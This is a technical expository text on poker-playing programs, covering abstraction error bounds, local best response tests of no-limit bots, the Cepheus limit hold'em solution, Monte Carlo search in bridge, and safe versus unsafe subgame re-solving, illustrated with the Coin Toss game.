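The proof requires that when two information sets are merged, such as two hands in the same bucket, every way the game can end from one can be paired with a way it can end from the other. In each pair, the other players must have gone through the same abstract information sets and actions, and so must the player from the merged decision onward. The ratio of chance probabilities must be the same for every pair, but payoffs may differ somewhat. The bound adds up errors over all the information sets, using the largest payoff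 difference in any pair for each one.

Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, allowed chance probabilities to differ as well, and weighted each error by the probability that play reaches it. In their example, a pair of aces is as far from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos when measured by the largest payoff difference, because in both comparisons the winner changes against some opposing hand. Weighting by probability makes aces and kings much more similar, since few opposing hands beat one and lose to the other. Their bound also grows with the number of decisions a player can face in one game, rather than with the number of information sets in the whole tree.

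Even so, the guarantee was weak in a very small game. In die-roll poker, each player rolls one private die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. The 36 possible pairs of rolls give only 11 different totals, so 11 groups are enough to lose no information in the last round. Kroer and Sandholm needed at least eight groups to get a bound smaller than the loss from always folding. They also showed that finding the abstraction with the best bound is NP-complete, even with one player and a tree two levels deep.

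Hold'em abstractions don't meet the matching requirement. Suppose a flop bucket contains a flush draw and a small pair. Nine turn cards might move the draw into a strong bucket, while only five do the same for the pair. The turn cards then can't be paired one-to-one so that both hands always land in the same bucket. Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* that the best practical abstraction algorithms violate the requirement.

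They derived an exact expression for the error that doesn't need it, but the expression depends on the particular strategy and on a best response to that strategy in the original game. Anyone who can compute that best response can calculate exploitability directly, so the result explains where abstraction error comes from but doesn't certify a program whose exploitability is unknown.

Without the requirement, there can't be a simple bound based on payoffs either. Kroer and Sandholm built a small zero-sum game in which merging two information sets causes no payoff error, because every payoff under one has an equal counterpart under the other. The player whose information sets are merged still loses half a unit, in a game with payoffs of about 1, because the opponent's earlier moves determine which of the two situations arises and the player needs to respond differently in each. *Computing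 Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) gives an imperfect-recall game in which CFR may settle on a strategy arbitrarily far below the best guaranteed payoff, even with no regret at any single decision.

### Why finer abstractions still won

Larger abstractions usually produced less exploitable strategies in limit hold'em, although nothing guaranteed this. In the 2011 tests, Johanson and colleagues varied the size of four kinds of card abstraction, and exploitability fell as size increased in all four. Two of the comparisons involved strict refinements in Waugh's sense. The University of Alberta's programs also improved over four years. The unmodified equilibrium strategy in its 2008 program Polaris was exploitable for 235 mbb/h, and its best 2010 entry for 135, although by then the team had better ways of grouping hands as well as more memory.

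Pathologies therefore seem uncommon when card abstractions for limit hold'em grow to competition size. This is probably because one extra distinction in Leduc hold'em changes a large part of the game, while competition abstractions add thousands of small distinctions whose effects can partly cancel out. But the tests didn't vary the bet sizes, so they don't rule out the kind of failure the pot-size bet caused in Leduc hold'em.

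Strategies from finer abstractions can also win matches even when they are more exploitable. Waugh's explanation is that they make fewer outright mistakes, meaning they play fewer dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. To measure such mistakes, Waugh calculated how much each Leduc strategy could lose to an opponent playing an equilibrium, rather than to any opponent. In a round-robin tournament of 25 strategies, this measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by total winnings, compared with 0.15 for exploitability.

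One strategy that ignored its private card in the first round was among the five least exploitable, because Waugh had solved it against an unabstracted opponent, but it finished 24th in the tournament. The strategy from the abstraction that distinguished all three private cards for both players was more exploitable than the one from the abstraction that merged jacks and queens, yet it finished seventh, two places ahead. None of its opponents adapted their play to exploit it.

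## How much abstraction-based programs could lose

Nobody can compute an exact best response in the competition version of no-limit hold'em, so until 2016 researchers could judge their programs only by how they did against each other. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling then introduced local best response (LBR) in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. LBR is a program that plays against the strategy under test. It has access to that strategy's probabilities but looks only one action ahead. Competition programs that had nearly tied with each other lost several big blinds a hand to it.

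### How local best response works

The program under test has to give its action probabilities for every hand it could hold, not just the one it was dealt. LBR then plays as follows:

1. At the start, treat all 1,225 hands the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by the probability that the opponent would take that action with it. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, this gives the opponent's exact range.
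3. Deal out the remaining public cards in every possible way to find $w$, the chance of winning a showdown against this range. If the pot is $P$ and calling costs $c$, the score for calling is $wP-(1-w)c$.
4. For each available bet $a$, find the probability $f$ that the opponent folds, and the chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't fold. The score for the bet is
$$fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big]$$
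5. Take the action with the highest score, or fold if no score is above zero.

The scores assume that both players check or call for the rest of the hand, apart from the possible fold in step 4.

In a made-up example on the river, the pot is 100 chips, and the opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand that beats LBR's or a weak one that loses to it. The opponent checks 20% of the strong hands and 80% of the weak ones. After a check, the opponent's range is therefore 20% strong and 80% weak, so LBR wins 80 chips on average by checking too.

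Suppose the opponent would fold half the weak hands to a 100-chip bet. Then $f$ is 0.4, $w'$ is 2/3, and the bet scores 100. If the opponent would fold every weak hand to an all-in bet of 500, only strong hands would call and that bet would score −20, so LBR bets 100 chips.

The assumption about later play is often wrong, but it affects only which actions LBR chooses. The reported result is what LBR actually wins over many hands against the real strategy. No strategy can win more on average than a true best response, so LBR's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

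The bound can be well below the true figure. Against an opponent who always calls, the best response is to wait for the river and go all-in with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. This strategy bets half its hands and wins about three quarters of those bets, which earns around 50 big blinds a hand with 200-big-blind stacks. LBR won only 34 big blinds a hand, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead, and some of those hands fell behind later. When Lisý and Bowling restricted LBR to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it won 49.

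### Four competition programs

The main test covered two versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't available in time. Each result comes from 50,000 deals, played once from each seat to reduce the effect of luck. The 56 bet sizes in the table are all-in and 55 others, ranging from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot. Where LBR chose actions only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the earlier rounds.

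| LBR's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| The program's own bet sizes | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

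Act1's worst result was a loss of 3,302 mbb/h, with a margin of error of 122. The other three programs had even larger losses in their worst results, so each of the four could lose at least about 3,180 mbb/h. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h. Yet the top three programs of 2016 were within 24 mbb/h of each other in direct play.

LBR usually did much better when it waited to bet, because early bets made opponents fold before they had put much money in the pot. More bet sizes didn't always help, and against Slumbot LBR won less with 56 than with two. A bet that looks best one action ahead can give up the chance to exploit a larger mistake later.

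These results are for an opponent who knows the program's exact probabilities. Human opponents have to infer a program's weaknesses from its play, and they win much less. The professionals who played Claudico in 2015 beat it by 91 mbb/h, according to Moravčík and colleagues.

### Cards or bets?

Lisý and Bowling concluded that grouping cards did considerably more harm than restricting bets. Their best evidence is the row where LBR used only the program's own bet sizes. The program didn't have to translate any bets there, and its stored strategy should be close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, so Hyperborean 2014's loss of 4,789 mbb/h must come almost entirely from treating different hands as the same. Allowing LBR other bet sizes raised the 2013 version's loss by only 319 mbb/h and didn't raise the 2014 version's at all.

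To look at bets separately, they also tested a program with no card abstraction, called "Full cards". Its only bets were pot-size and all-in, and it played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Solving it still took almost 2 terabytes of memory and about 14 processor-years.

| Opponent | Bets available to the opponent | Program's loss (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---:|
| Exact best response | Pot, all-in | 90 |
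| LBR | Pot, all-in | −536 |
| LBR | Minimum, 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, all-in | 1,849 |
| LBR | 56 sizes | 2,403 |
| LBR, against soft translation | 56 sizes | 1,981 |

The program was nearly unexploitable as long as opponents used only the two bets in its abstraction. Having to translate other bets raised its exploitability by more than 2,200 mbb/h. Soft translation, which chooses randomly between nearby sizes, reduced the measured loss only a little.

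So a program can lose several big blinds per hand from grouping cards alone, or from restricting bets alone. The figures don't establish which does more harm. Giving LBR extra bet sizes had little effect against Hyperborean, but this is weak evidence that Hyperborean's bet restriction was harmless, because LBR, unlike a true best response, sometimes wins less when it has more options. The Full cards program isn't a fair comparison either, since it had unusually few bet sizes and only half as much money to lose. A better test would remove one program's card abstraction and bet restriction in turn, with the same stacks.

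Limit hold'em has no bet sizes to restrict, and card grouping led to much smaller losses there. Hyperborean's 2011 limit program was exploitable for 106 mbb/h. One reason is that a limit player can put at most 24 big blinds into a pot, so confusing two hands loses less. No-limit programs also have to store many more betting sequences, which leaves memory for fewer buckets. Some of the losses from card grouping in no-limit therefore come indirectly from covering more bets.

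The −536 in the table also shows that a negative LBR result is uninformative, since exploitability can't be below zero and here it was at least 90. For the same reason, LBR's failure to beat DeepStack in any setting doesn't prove that DeepStack has low exploitability. The results also don't rank the programs reliably. LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, but a better opponent might have found larger mistakes in Act1.

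### Later tests of Slumbot

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced LBR's assumption about later play with a neural network. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding a best response is a one-player learning problem. The program samples an opponent's hand from the exact range, searches possible continuations, and uses the network to estimate the value of positions beyond the search. It learns from the results of its own games, so it needs no poker-specific rule for valuing a hand. Against an opponent who called half the time and otherwise raised at random, the program won 47.9 big blinds a hand, compared with LBR's best result of 24.4.

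The team then tested it on a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, using data files from Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, and it won 1,259 mbb/h with pot-size and all-in bets. LBR had won less than this when it chose actions in every round, but much more, 4,020, when it waited. Timbers and colleagues took the difference as a sign of how much LBR depends on hand-tuning.

The comparison turned out to involve two different versions of Slumbot. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, received the same version as Timbers's team, and Jackson confirmed that it differed from the one used in the original LBR test. When they ran LBR against this version, it won 1,388 mbb/h (margin 150), and waiting for two rounds no longer helped.

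Their own method won 1,774 (margin 137). It computes the best reply to Slumbot's known strategy for the next part of the hand and estimates the value of later positions as if both players would play an equilibrium from there. It repeats the calculation as the hand continues.

This is still a lower bound, and probably not a tight one. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that a method assuming perfect play beyond its depth limit can't steer the game toward mistakes the opponent will make there. In their poker and battleship experiments, using the opponent's actual strategy beyond the limit more than doubled winnings against opponents who made such mistakes. They were studying how to exploit an opponent while limiting the risk of being exploited in return, but the same problem affects the Slumbot result.

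Slumbot is still a common benchmark. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used self-play on a single graphics card to train a neural network that chooses its own bet sizes. The network played about evenly with the latest Slumbot. That is a good result for so little hardware, but a tie with Slumbot doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit.

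### Limit hold'em without lossy abstraction

In limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues avoided the problem in 2015 by solving the game without lossy abstraction. Their program, Cepheus, would lose an average of only 0.986 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand) to an opponent that exploited it perfectly.

The first obstacle was storage, since the strategy and regrets would have filled 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. The team rounded the numbers to integers and ordered them so that they compressed by a factor of about 13. They also split the game into 110,565 subgames. For each one, a computer loaded the data from its disk, updated it and saved it, which added only about 5% to the running time.

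The second obstacle was computing time. In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly early can build up such a large negative regret that many iterations may pass before the algorithm tries it again, even if it has become useful. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every update, so the action returns as soon as it does better than the current strategy. The run took 1,579 iterations of about an hour each and used 900 processor-core years. The team used the final strategy instead of the usual average strategy, and the average turned out to be more exploitable.

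Cepheus then served as a nearly perfect opponent for older limit programs. Every other program in the table played two million games against it.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

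Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable but lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 version did. Its designers had solved a very fine abstraction in separate pieces, which improved its ordinary play but weakened it against a worst-case opponent. Cepheus wins only from mistakes that lose money against equilibrium play. For the same reason, the no-limit programs' losses to LBR don't indicate how much they would lose to an equilibrium strategy.

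No-limit hold'em is far too large for the same approach. By Johanson's counts, the competition version has about $10^{147}$ times as many information sets as limit, so compressing the game by a factor of 13 makes no practical difference. A no-limit program could keep every card distinction only if it left out nearly all the bets, as the Full cards program did.

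## Why part of a hidden-information game cannot be solved alone

A program that waits until the river to compute its strategy has to consider only one set of public cards and one betting history, so it can use much finer buckets and more bet sizes than a program that covers the whole game in advance. Chess and Go programs also search forward from the current position, and researchers solved checkers by splitting it into smaller independent parts.

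This works because both players can see everything that matters in a chess position, so its value doesn't depend on how they reached it. But the value of a poker situation depends on the players' ranges, and therefore on the strategies both players used earlier in the hand, as in the river example above with a pair of aces.

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to show that the dependence goes further. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns \$0.50 if it is heads and costs \$0.50 if it is tails. Otherwise player 1 plays, and player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses \$1 if the guess is right and wins \$1 if it is wrong.

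Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 guesses tails. Playing with heads earns player 1 an average of $q-(1-q)=2q-1$, and playing with tails earns $1-2q$. Since player 1 can choose the better of selling and playing for each side of the coin, the average over both sides is

$$\tfrac12\max(0.5,\;2q-1)+\tfrac12\max(-0.5,\;1-2q)=\left|q-\tfrac34\right|$$

Player 1 sells heads and plays tails if $q$ is below 3/4, and sells tails and plays heads if $q$ is above 3/4. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of zero only with $q=3/4$, and can't do better because player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin.

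Swapping the sale values makes selling heads cost \$0.50 and selling tails earn \$0.50. The guessing subgame does not change, but player 1's best average becomes $|q-1/4|$, so player 2 should now guess tails only a quarter of the time.

| Probability of guessing tails | Player 1's best average | After swapping the sale values |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | \$0.75 | \$0.25 |
| 1/4 | \$0.50 | \$0 |
| 1/2 | \$0.25 | \$0.25 |
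| 3/4 | \$0 | \$0.50 |
| 1 | \$0.25 | \$0.75 |

Player 2 couldn't work out how to guess even by knowing player 1's equilibrium range. In both versions, player 1 must play equally often with heads and tails in equilibrium, since otherwise player 2 could profit by always guessing the likelier side. Every guess then earns player 2 zero on average. In the first version, $q=3/4$ is right because player 1 would respond to any other value by changing which coins to sell, and that decision lies outside the subgame.

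### Searching over sampled deals

Bridge programs usually search by dealing the hidden cards at random many times, solving each deal as if all the cards were face up, and choosing the action with the best average result. This method is called perfect information Monte Carlo search. According to *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010), GIB, introduced in 1998, was the first full-featured bridge program to use it, and by 2001 it had a reputation as the strongest in the world.

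*Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) studied search in bridge and identified two errors that remain no matter how many deals a program samples.

Strategy fusion is the error of assuming that a player can use a different strategy in each deal when the player can't tell the deals apart. Suppose a program can either take 50 cents or bet a dollar on whether a hidden coin is heads or tails. The bet is worth nothing on average. But a search that samples possible deals and solves each one with the coin visible finds a winning guess every time, so it values the bet at a dollar and the program turns down the 50 cents. If the alternative were to pay 50 cents, the program would still overvalue the bet but would be right to choose it. In poker, the same kind of search would find no value in bluffing, because it assumes the opponent can see the cards and would never fold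 to a bluff.

The second error, non-locality, comes from ignoring how the opponent's private information affects which positions arise. Suppose selling heads in Coin Toss earns \$1 and selling tails costs \$1. Player 1 can't do better than sell when the coin lands heads and has nothing to lose by playing when it lands tails, so player 2 should always guess tails. A search over sampled deals finds heads and tails equally often, so it gives both guesses the same value. Weighting the deals by how player 1 is likely to act would fix this case but not the original Coin Toss, where the correct weights still leave every guess tied.

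These errors weaken bridge programs. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998) tested sampling on a large database of bridge problems, and it solved 66% of them. Their own algorithm, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95%, and they used it to find five errors in the expert text behind the database. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) presents a variant of sampling that waits longer before treating the cards as face up. It improved play most in games where strategy fusion is a serious problem.

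Still, sampling has produced expert-level programs for bridge and for skat, a three-player German card game. Long and colleagues tested it against equilibrium strategies on small artificial game trees. Sampling did worst when players could still change the result with their last move, probably because the search then evaluates moves as if the important decisions could always be made later, with all the hidden information revealed.

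In skat, about 15% of games are still undecided with three tricks left. In 3,000 of these, sampling lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a solution computed by CFR. Because only about 15% of deals are still undecided at that point, the loss over a typical tournament of 180 deals is about 11 points, while luck produces a standard deviation of 778. The comparison covers only the last three tricks, and CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with three players.

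Poker is less suited to this method because bets don't directly reveal any cards, and the uncertainty about hidden hands can last until the showdown. In bridge or skat, every card played reveals something about a hidden hand, so the number of possible deals shrinks quickly.

### Early poker programs that solved during play

Poker researchers instead tried to solve the later rounds with the cards still hidden. The PsOpti programs had joined stages that were solved separately, but all in advance. Gilpin and Sandholm's 2006 limit hold'em program, GS1, computed its strategy in advance for only the first two rounds. After the flop betting, it used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand, then solved an abstraction of the last two rounds with a linear program.

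A 2006 Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Computer poker program sets its own Texas Hold'em strategy*, reported that GS1 outperformed the two leading commercial programs. Gilpin and Sandholm later said only that it was competitive with them. One weakness was that its precomputed part assumed no betting on the turn or river, which made GS1 vulnerable to slow-playing, where an opponent with a strong hand pretends to be weak early on to win larger bets later.

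GS2, their next program, included the turn in its precomputed model and used 343,513 games that the commercial program Sparbot had played against itself to estimate the river betting. The model's linear program took six days to solve. GS2 then discarded the turn strategy, because it could compute a better one once the public cards were dealt. The precomputed model shared 900 turn buckets across all possible boards. During play, GS2 used 10 turn buckets and 100 river buckets for the one board on the table, and it could usually solve the resulting linear program in under a minute. The extra detail was especially useful because bets double in size on the last two rounds.

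In matches of 50,000 hands each, GS2 beat GS1 by 31 mbb/h and roughly tied with the two commercial programs. But neither GS1 nor GS2 had a precomputed strategy for the last two rounds, so the matches couldn't show whether solving during play was better than looking up a strategy computed in advance. The next program in the series, GS3, precomputed its strategy for all four rounds and beat GS2 easily.

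### Endgame solving

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, brought the idea to no-limit hold'em and compared it with a full blueprint. Their program works as follows:

1. Follow the blueprint until the river card appears.
2. For each of the 1,081 hands a player could hold, look up how likely the blueprint was to produce that player's earlier actions. Multiply the probabilities for each pair of hands, use zero for pairs that share a card, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
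3. Calculate each hand's chance of winning against the opponent's range, and group hands with similar chances.
4. Load a set of bet sizes prepared in advance for the actual pot and stacks.
5. Solve this smaller game exactly with a linear program, and use the solution for the rest of the hand.

GS1 and GS2 had treated the two players' ranges as independent, which ignores that both players can't hold the same card. Step 3 also improves on ordinary card abstraction, which usually measures hands against a random opponent.

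Ganzfried and Sandholm give an example in which the program holds 8♦ T♥ and the public cards are J♣ 6♠ 2♣ K♦ Q♣. This hand ranks 296th from the bottom of the 1,081 possible hands. According to the blueprint, however, the opponent would never have reached the river this way with a worse hand, so the program's hand has no chance of winning and goes into the lowest bucket. After the opponent checked, the program took seven seconds to compute a solution, which was to check 74% of the time and otherwise bluff, mostly with bets of two thirds of the pot or the whole pot.

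Step 4 corrects the pot size if action translation got it wrong earlier in the hand. The ranges can still be wrong, because the blueprint's probabilities are for the translated bet instead of the real one.

### How endgame solving can fail

The method fixes both ranges before it solves the subgame, as if the opponent could no longer change how they play earlier in the hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm illustrate the danger with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing the result. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose the blueprint has player 1 do this. Every choice by player 2 then earns zero on average, so a solver may correctly return always playing rock as an equilibrium strategy for the subgame. If player 1 notices, they can switch to paper and win every time, even though neither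 the blueprint nor the solver contains an error.

If the blueprint is inaccurate, the solver may rate one of player 2's guesses above the other instead of finding a tie. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the Coin Toss blueprint has player 1 play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The coin is then heads in 60% of the cases where player 2 has to guess, so the solver has player 2 guess heads every time. Player 1 can exploit this by selling heads and playing tails, which earns an average of \$0.75.

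The blueprint's strategy for player 2 was poor. It guessed heads half the time, guessed tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeited, which pays player 1 a dollar. But this strategy could lose at most \$0.50 on average, so solving the subgame made player 2 more exploitable. Brown and Sandholm call such solving unsafe. Safe re-solving adds constraints so that exploitability can't rise above the blueprint's.

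### Why the unsafe method often worked

Despite these failures, endgame solving improved the Carnegie Mellon program in matches. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested a version of the program that won the 2014 competition, with and without endgame solving, against the two strongest programs from 2013. To reduce the effect of luck, they counted only hands in which both versions reached the river.

| Opponent | Hands counted | Improvement (mbb/h) | 95% margin |
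|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean | 173,568 | 87 | 50 |
| Slumbot | 318,700 | 29 | 25 |

About 30% of all hands met this condition, so the improvement over a whole match was much smaller. The test also doesn't show which part of the method helped, because several things changed at once. The new version had finer buckets, bet sizes suited to the real pot and an exact solution, and it mixed its actions on the river, while the old one always took the most likely action.

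Endgame solving succeeds here partly because the opponent still has decisions to make on the river. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1 can punish a bad reply only by changing a choice made before the endgame. But if a poker strategy folds too often on the river, the opponent can punish it by bluffing more on the river. The solver takes that response into account, so its solution avoids many of the mistakes an opponent could exploit. Ganzfried and Sandholm proved that if every strategy that is highly exploitable in the full game is also exploitable within the endgame, then an accurate endgame solution has low exploitability in the full game. They call the result "somewhat trivial", and they didn't establish how well hold'em meets the condition.

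The blueprints also left a lot of room for improvement. Brown and Sandholm measured how much in turn hold'em and two versions of flop hold'em, a small one and a large one with more betting options. These are shortened no-limit games for which they could calculate exploitability. They computed blueprints with different numbers of buckets on the last round, then solved that round again using each blueprint's ranges.

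| Game | Buckets | Blueprint (mbb/h) | After unsafe solving (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 |
| Small flop hold'em | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.0 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 |
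| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 |

Unsafe solving removed more than three quarters of the blueprint's exploitability in eight of the nine cases, but in the ninth it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. That failure came with the best of the three blueprints for large flop hold'em, so improving the blueprint isn't a reliable protection. A blueprint close to equilibrium may leave more strategies nearly tied, as in Coin Toss, but unsafe solving didn't fail with the finest blueprint for small flop hold'em. Nobody can calculate these figures for full no-limit hold'em, so a team that used unsafe solving there couldn't check whether it had made its program more exploitable.

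## Re-solving the rest of the hand without adding weaknesses

Unlike unsafe solving, a safe method has to work whatever range the opponent has in the subgame. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) presented the first method with this guarantee. It needs only one number for each hand the opponent may hold.

### Letting the opponent opt out

The number is the most the opponent could earn with that hand against the blueprint, from the start of the subgame on. Call it $v(h,\sigma)$, where $h$ is the hand and $\sigma$ is the blueprint. Let $\sigma'$ be the strategy that follows the blueprint outside the subgame and a new solution inside it. If

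$$v(h,\sigma')\le v(h,\sigma)\quad\text{for every hand } h,$$

then $\sigma'$ is no more exploitable than $\sigma$.

The proof works backward from the subgame. At the opponent's last decision before the subgame, actions that lead into it are worth no more than they were before re-solving, because of the inequality. Other actions are worth the same, because the program's strategy after them hasn't changed. The opponent's best action is therefore worth no more either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the game, so the proof covers every change the opponent could make to their earlier play.

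To find a strategy that satisfies the inequality, the program solves a modified subgame:

1. Deal the hands with probabilities that reflect chance and the program's own earlier play. Ignore the opponent's earlier play, since they may have used any strategy.
2. Let the opponent see their hand and choose whether to enter the subgame or stop. Stopping pays $v(h,\sigma)$.
3. If the opponent enters, continue as in the real game.
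4. Solve this game, keep the program's strategy and discard the opponent's.

The opponent can stop with every hand, so they can always earn the stored values. In equilibrium, they can't earn more than that on average, because the program could play the blueprint. If the new strategy let any hand earn more by entering, the opponent would enter with that hand and stop with the rest, which would raise their average above this limit. The inequality therefore holds for every hand.

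In Coin Toss, player 2's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeit. If player 1 plays instead of selling, player 1 earns on average nothing with heads and \$0.50 with tails, so these are the payments for stopping. Suppose that under the new strategy player 2 never forfeits and guesses tails with probability $q$. Player 1 then earns $2q-1$ by playing with heads and $1-2q$ by playing with tails, so the inequality requires $q$ to be between 1/4 and 1/2. This rules out always guessing heads, which is unsafe because player 1 would earn \$1 by playing with tails.

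Player 1's best average over the whole game is $|q-3/4|$, so the new strategy can lose between \$0.25 and \$0.50, compared with \$0.50 for the blueprint. But the blueprint also satisfies the inequality, so a solver might return it unchanged, including its pointless forfeits.

Burch and colleagues also wanted to save storage, and recovering the old strategy is enough for that. A program can store its strategy for the early rounds and one value per hand at the start of each subgame, then reconstruct the rest when needed. Their algorithm CFR-D (the D is for decomposition) saves memory the same way while computing the strategy. In each iteration, it solves the subgames one at a time, uses the resulting values to update the strategy for the early rounds, and discards the subgame solutions. CFR-D could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes of memory instead of more than 200 terabytes, but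 it would have taken too long.

One test of re-solving in Leduc hold'em started from a nearly exact equilibrium and discarded the strategy for the second betting round. The exploitability of the re-solved strategy approached zero as the number of CFR iterations grew, but with unsafe solving it leveled off at about 0.08 chips per hand.

In a second test, the blueprint came from an abstraction and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving without abstraction reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at about 0.39. The unsafe version did better by about 0.004 chips per hand in direct play against the original blueprint, which makes sense because it assumes the opponent is following the blueprint, as was true in that match.

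The guarantee is weaker when the calculations are inexact. If each stored value may be too low by up to $\varepsilon_S$, and the program solves the modified subgame to within $\varepsilon_R$, exploitability can rise by up to $(N-1)\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_R$, where $N$ is the number of hands the opponent may hold. On the river in hold'em, $N$ is 1,081, so the bound is useful only if the stored values are very accurate.

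### Maximizing the margin

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, set out to make the strategy better instead of just no worse. They define a hand's margin as the amount by which the new strategy reduces what that hand can earn. Ordinary re-solving requires only that no margin is negative. Max-margin solving makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

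$$\max_{\sigma'}\;\min_h\;\big[v(h,\sigma)-v(h,\sigma')\big]$$

If an opponent's best response reaches the subgame, exploitability falls by at least the smallest margin times the probability of reaching it. A program can compute the strategy by linear programming or by running CFR on another modified subgame, in which the opponent chooses a starting hand and every payoff is reduced by the stored value for that hand. The opponent will pick the hand with the smallest margin, so the program has to raise that margin first.

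In Coin Toss, the margins are $1-2q$ for heads and $2q-1/2$ for tails. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at $q=3/8$, where both are \$0.25. Player 1's best average falls from \$0.50 to \$0.375.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* compares the methods on about 2,000 small subgames of no-limit hold'em. The blueprint was an improved version of Nyx, which had finished second in the 2014 competition. Unsafe solving produced mostly large negative margins. Ordinary re-solving produced positive margins that were far below the maximum, and max-margin solving produced much larger ones. Positive margins guarantee that the strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but negative margins don't prove that it is more exploitable, because the opponent may have no good way to reach the subgame with the hands that gain.

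### Crediting the opponent's earlier mistakes

Max-margin solving still guards against some hands that a sensible opponent wouldn't bring to the subgame. In Coin Toss, player 1 can sell heads for \$0.50, while playing it earns nothing against the blueprint. Player 1 therefore gives up \$0.50 by playing heads, an amount Brown and Sandholm call a gift. Player 2 can let heads earn up to \$0.50 more in the guessing game without making it worth playing, which lets player 2 defend better against tails.

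Their method, reach subgame solving, sums the gifts along the opponent's path to the subgame and adds the total to the payment for stopping. Heads is now worth \$0.50 instead of zero, so re-solving allows any $q$ from 1/4 to 3/4, which includes the optimal strategy. Max-margin solving with the same change picks $q=1/2$ and reduces player 1's best average to \$0.25.

Player 2 has to divide gifts between subgames. Suppose a public chance event follows the decision to play and leads to one of two identical guessing games with equal probability. If player 2 re-solves only one of them, it can let player 1 earn \$1 more with heads there, since player 1 reaches that game only half the time. But if player 2 allows this in both, player 1 earns \$1 by playing heads, which is more than by selling. A program that re-solves whatever subgame it reaches has in effect re-solved them all, so it can allow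 only \$0.50 more in each.

A gift may also be smaller than the blueprint suggests. If selling led to another subgame that player 2 also re-solved, selling heads might no longer be worth \$0.50. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on each gift, counting only alternatives that end the game immediately, such as folding.

### Using estimated equilibrium values

All these methods compare the new strategy with what the opponent could earn against the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, the opponent could earn a lot, so the constraints are loose for some hands. Brown and Sandholm instead set the payment for stopping to an estimate of what each hand would earn if both players played well. In Coin Toss, the correct values are \$0.50 for heads and −\$0.50 for tails, and only the optimal $q=3/4$ satisfies both constraints.

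The table shows what each method does in Coin Toss, assuming player 2's new strategy never forfeits.

| Method | Probability of guessing tails | Player 1's best average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blueprint (forfeits 1/4 of the time) | 1/4 | \$0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 0 | \$0.75 |
| Re-solving | 1/4 to 1/2 | \$0.25 to \$0.50 |
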